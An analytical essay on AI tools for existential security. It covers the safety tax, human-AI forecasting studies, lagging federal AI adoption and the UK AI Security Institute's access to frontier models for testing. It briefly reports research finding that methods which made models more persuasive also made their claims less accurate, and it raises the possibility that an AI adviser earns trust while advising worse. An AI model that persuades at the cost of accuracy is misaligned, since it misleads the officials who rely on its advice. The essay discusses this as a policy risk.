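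This calculation leaves out the harm a faulty tool can do. A test that wrongly clears a dangerous model does more harm the more people trust it. If a wrong result does as much damage as a right one does good, the tool's step counts for 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6, and the total falls to 7.5%. Raising the tool's reliability from 0.8 to 0.9 then improves the total by a third, compared with an eighth when the harm is left out. Raising a weaker step from 0.5 to 0.6 improves it by only a fifth. A funder should therefore find out what happens when a tool is wrong before paying to persuade officials to use it.

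### Tools worth hurrying

In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue that people worried about existential risk should speed up particular uses of AI instead of waiting for them to appear. They recommend three kinds:

- Tools for judgement help people see problems coming and plan for them. Examples are forecasting systems and automatic fact-checkers.
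- Tools for coordination help groups reach agreements and keep them. Negotiation software could search for a deal without revealing either side's secrets, and AI inspectors could check that countries are obeying a treaty.
- Tools for specific risks include automated safety research, better information security, and systems that stop people from synthesising dangerous viruses.

Their main argument is that when AI is improving quickly, speeding up a protective capability by a few months may be enough for it to arrive before the dangerous one it guards against.

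Suppose a virus-screening system could arrive anywhere from 12 months before to 24 months after AI that helps people make such viruses, with every date in that range equally likely. The chance that it comes too late is 67%. Bringing it forward by three months lowers that chance to 58% and cuts the average time without protection from 8 months to 6.1. If the system is certain to be two years late, a three-month speed-up can't make it arrive before the AI, though it still removes an eighth of the unprotected time. Small speed-ups are therefore most valuable when it is still uncertain which will arrive first.

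Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest four ways to get safety tools to decision-makers sooner. People can collect data and write tests for a tool's task, such as a record of known decision errors for training an AI adviser. They can build software around existing models to improve their performance on the task. They can persuade AI companies and governments to give the tool enough computing power. Or they can remove obstacles that have little to do with AI, for example by making the tool easier to use or preparing an institution to adopt it. A group can usually start on any of these without anyone else's agreement, whereas delaying a dangerous technology may require broad consent.

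They thought that about 30% of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on this in 2025, and that more than half might eventually work on related projects. They give no calculation for these figures, and the strength of the case varies greatly from tool to tool.

### Markets, misuse and racing

Companies will probably build and sell any useful tool. Grants might then only pay for work that would have happened anyway, or that AI systems could soon do for almost nothing. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) accept that these effects can shrink the benefit, but point out that markets may take a year or two to adjust. In the screening example, if companies respond by cutting their own work and a three-month speed-up shrinks to one month, the chance of the tool arriving too late falls by 2.8 percentage points instead of 8.3.

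The objection is strongest for tools with many buyers, such as cyber defence. The British government alone is putting £70 million into a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in infrastructure and £60 million into a "National Cyber Shield", according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. Software that verifies compliance with an AI treaty has almost no buyers, so philanthropists can probably speed up its development more.

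Nearsightedness is a problem here too, because new technology can make early work useless, as deep learning did to older translation software. Forethought therefore prefers good datasets, which later models can also learn from, to software that depends on the quirks of a current model.

Misuse is harder to answer. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt admit that coordination tools could help a small group gain and keep power, or let people extort concessions by committing themselves to threats. Tools for judgement have a similar problem, because an AI that explains things well may also be good at misleading people. In large experiments published in *Science*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. An AI adviser trained to win officials' agreement could therefore give worse advice while earning more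 trust.

Some of the tools may also speed up AI development. Negotiation software should have little effect, since any excitement it creates would be partly offset by the talent it draws away from other AI work. Automated safety research is riskier because the same methods could automate capabilities research. If a tool reduces risk by 0.3 percentage points but brings dangerous AI forward by two months, and each lost month adds 0.1 points of risk, only a third of its benefit is left. Funders of tools like this one need some control over who uses them and for what, as well as early delivery.

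### The safety tax

The *safety tax* (or alignment tax), which is the extra cost of making AI safe, also affects when a tool is most useful. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* describes Christiano's distinction between reducing the tax and finding ways to pay it.

In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt treats the tax as varying with the technology's capability. Some problems have a solution that works more or less forever. Fire-resistant materials, for example, still work in much larger buildings. With other problems, such as computer security, each advance opens new ways to attack, so spending on safety never ends. Many problems are a mixture. He measures both capability and safety by the total investment needed to reach them, and the tax is the ratio of the two. He expects the tax typically to rise to a peak and then settle at a lower level. For AI, he thinks the peak will probably come when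 systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent.

The table gives an invented example in which developers will spend at most 20% as much on safety as on capabilities.

| Total invested in capabilities | Safety investment needed | Safety tax | Tax with a tool that cuts the cost by a third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 billion | $5 billion | 5% | 3.3% |
| $1 trillion | $300 billion | 30% | 20% |
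| $10 trillion | $1 trillion | 10% | 6.7% |

Developers pay enough for safety at the first and last stages even without the tool. At the middle stage, they do so only if the tool has arrived. If it arrives after the peak, it saves them money but no longer prevents a catastrophe. It can arrive long before the peak and still be useful, as long as it works on the more capable systems.

Coordination tools could also close the gap by raising the cost developers would accept. An agreement that raised it from 20% to 30% would have the same effect as cutting the cost by a third.

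Nobody knows how high the peak is. Suppose it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 3% and 300% on a logarithmic scale. Developers willing to pay 20% then have a 41% chance of paying enough, and the tool raises that chance to 50%.

They might also pay the safety tax on only some tasks. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes using expensive, very safe AI agents only for tasks that could lead to catastrophe, which are fewer than 1% of the total. If the safe agents cost 20 times as much as ordinary ones and do 1% of the tasks, total costs rise by 19%, which would be affordable in the example. But someone has to recognise the dangerous tasks beforehand, and a task wrongly classed as harmless gets no extra protection.

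### Whether AI advice improves decisions

The case for judgement tools depends on people making better decisions with AI advice. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues asked 991 people to forecast the answers to six questions. Those who could consult a strong language model were 24% to 28% more accurate than those who had a weaker model that made no numerical predictions.

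The researchers designed one of the two strong assistants to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened. It helped almost as much as the assistant they told to reason like a superforecaster. People may have benefited mostly from having to think a question through, which is encouraging, but the result also suggests that they couldn't easily tell good advice from bad.

A larger body of evidence is less favourable. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Teams gained when the people were better than the AI and lost when the AI was better, probably because people overruled it when it was right.

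These results may not hold for the much stronger models of 2026, but they suggest that an agency can't assume that buying a good adviser will improve its decisions. Its staff need practice in judging when to follow the advice, and they can only get it if someone later checks whether they or the adviser was right. AI systems that forecast export-control problems or cyberattacks could build up a record of such checks within months, but systems that advise on whether to stop a dangerous training run couldn't, because those decisions are rare and nobody sees what the other choice would have led to.

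### How far governments have got

In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) argued that the American federal government was falling behind private companies in using AI and that the gap would probably grow. Private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and the Department of Defense held 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts. She blamed scarce technical staff, slow procurement, old computer systems, legal requirements, and incentives that punish officials for a failed experiment more than they reward a successful one.

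Adoption has since sped up. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 uses of AI at 41 agencies in 2025, 69% more than the year before. Part of that rise may reflect clearer reporting rules, and of the projects whose stage agencies reported, almost 60% were still trials or had not been deployed. Gallup polling also shows that federal and state employees have taken up AI quickly over two years, though they still trail workers in the leading private industries.

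To test a frontier model, an agency also needs much more than officials who can draft letters with a chatbot. Since the start of 2025, the government has advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly require AI expertise. More than 85% of the high-impact systems it has deployed lack some of the required information about how the agency manages their risks. In terms of the four steps, agencies increasingly have AI tools, but there is little evidence that their staff know when to trust them.

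Getting funding is also slow. According to Brookings, the budget process begins a year and a half before the fiscal year, which starts in October. If an official sees a promising tool in December 2026 and waits for the next full budget round, she can't buy it until October 2028. Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder is several months before that. Special funds for modernising technology can be faster, but they require a lot of paperwork.

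Vaintrob worries as much about haste as about delay. If agencies do little now and a crisis forces them to automate, they will have less time for testing and less ability to oversee their suppliers. She suggests preparing teams of outside experts whom agencies could call on, and tools they could deploy quickly. This only partly solves the problem, since agencies would still have to approve the tools and train staff to use them during the crisis. A reader of *The AI Adoption Gap* on the EA Forum thought it needed a fuller discussion of the downsides, starting with governments' growing dependence on AI. That dependence could be dangerous if officials who rely on a company's models have to decide whether to restrict that company.

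### Who can test and use the strongest models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how well the steps can work and where they still fail. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) describes AISI's testing team as the largest of any government-backed AI body. AISI says in its Frontier AI Trends Report that it has studied more than 30 frontier systems, in areas including hacking, chemistry and biology.

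In December 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that the tested models had no safeguards against hacking and that the result doesn't show they could evade a capable security team.

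The institute had expected to use this test for several months. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 5 hours and 18 minutes, for $50 of computing, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini*. The prime minister received the findings before they became public and before he called for a clear line to keep people in control of AI. But OpenAI had released the model two weeks earlier. The company says that the institute tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards.

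Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to disconnect systems that don't need the internet and to fix weaknesses within hours. He said none of this was new and the necessary tools already existed. A cyberattack the week before had shut millions of British benefit claimants out of many online services, and they were still locked out on the fifth day. Better tests would have helped the department responsible for those services little, because it hadn't acted on old advice.

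Governments and companies sometimes act at once. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* describes how they took sites offline on 22 October after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Delaying a frontier model is much harder than switching off a website, which is a simple step that its owner has clear authority to take.

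The institute's access to models also depends on goodwill, because it has no legal power to make companies share them (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. The White House then asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep other new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. A US official explained that "they're American companies" (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The institute regained access after 17 days.

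Earlier in September, the institute's director had told a parliamentary committee that it still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. The White House request showed how quickly that access could change. A 17-day gap would take up more than half of a month-long test before release. The £120 million that the British government added to the institute's budget in October can't secure permission from Washington.

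Defenders face similar uncertainty. Anthropic and OpenAI first offer their strongest hacking models to selected partners, through Project Glasswing and Daybreak, so that the partners can find and fix their own weaknesses. In *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, Constantin (2026) relays a CNBC report that the government now has to approve the partners. The White House calls participation voluntary. Two months later, companies were still unsure how the "trusted partner" programme worked, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*. The government's review of new models is reportedly classified and exempts open models, which anyone can download and run.

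The exemption limits how long a restricted release can protect anyone. The AI Security Institute found that recent open models hack about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. It may widen again if open models can't match the latest advances.

If the gap between a restricted release and the public release of a similar tool stays at four to seven months, a hospital that needs a year to approve a defensive tool will get it five to eight months after attackers can download a similar one. A hospital that can approve it in three months will have a head start of one to four months, but only if it gets the tool on the day of the restricted release. Organisations outside the partner programmes may have no head start.

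### How access changes the timing

Leaving research until later is more attractive if decision-makers will have good access to safety tools. Suppose that in 2029 AI systems can help build a tool that would lower the risk by one percentage point if everyone who needed it used it. If the three steps after building the tool each have a 0.8 chance of success, the expected reduction is 0.51 points. If each has a 0.5 chance, it is 0.125 points. Research that makes the tool 10% better is therefore worth about four times as much in the first case. A funder who expects governments and companies to be ready has a stronger reason to save her money for 2029.

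If she expects them not to be ready, raising one step from 0.5 to 0.6 adds twice as much as making the tool 10% better. She also can't leave this until 2029, because an agency that needs nearly two years to get a budget and another six months to train its staff must start by mid-2026 to be ready at the end of 2028. Some of the delay is therefore already unavoidable. AI systems may soon write the software in a day, but they can't make a budget year start sooner or give officials a year's experience of using it.

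The best place to do this work depends on the deadline. If Kokotajlo's timelines are right, ordinary federal procurement is too slow, and preparation should focus mainly on people who can already use the strongest models, such as AI companies' safety staff, their outside evaluators and AISI. If Ord's are right, there is time to rebuild an agency's computer systems and hire technical staff who will still be there in the 2030s.

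On either timeline, the preparation should still be useful when today's models are obsolete. Vaintrob recommends letting one agency's approval of a system count at others, agreeing on standard contract terms and building secure places to test new systems, all of which meet that standard. So does Inspect, AISI's free evaluation software, which several other national institutes already use.

Establishing the authority to delay a model requires the least technology. A government or company can decide now which test results would lead to a delay and who would order it. Agreeing on this will be much harder after a bad result, if the planned release is only two weeks away.
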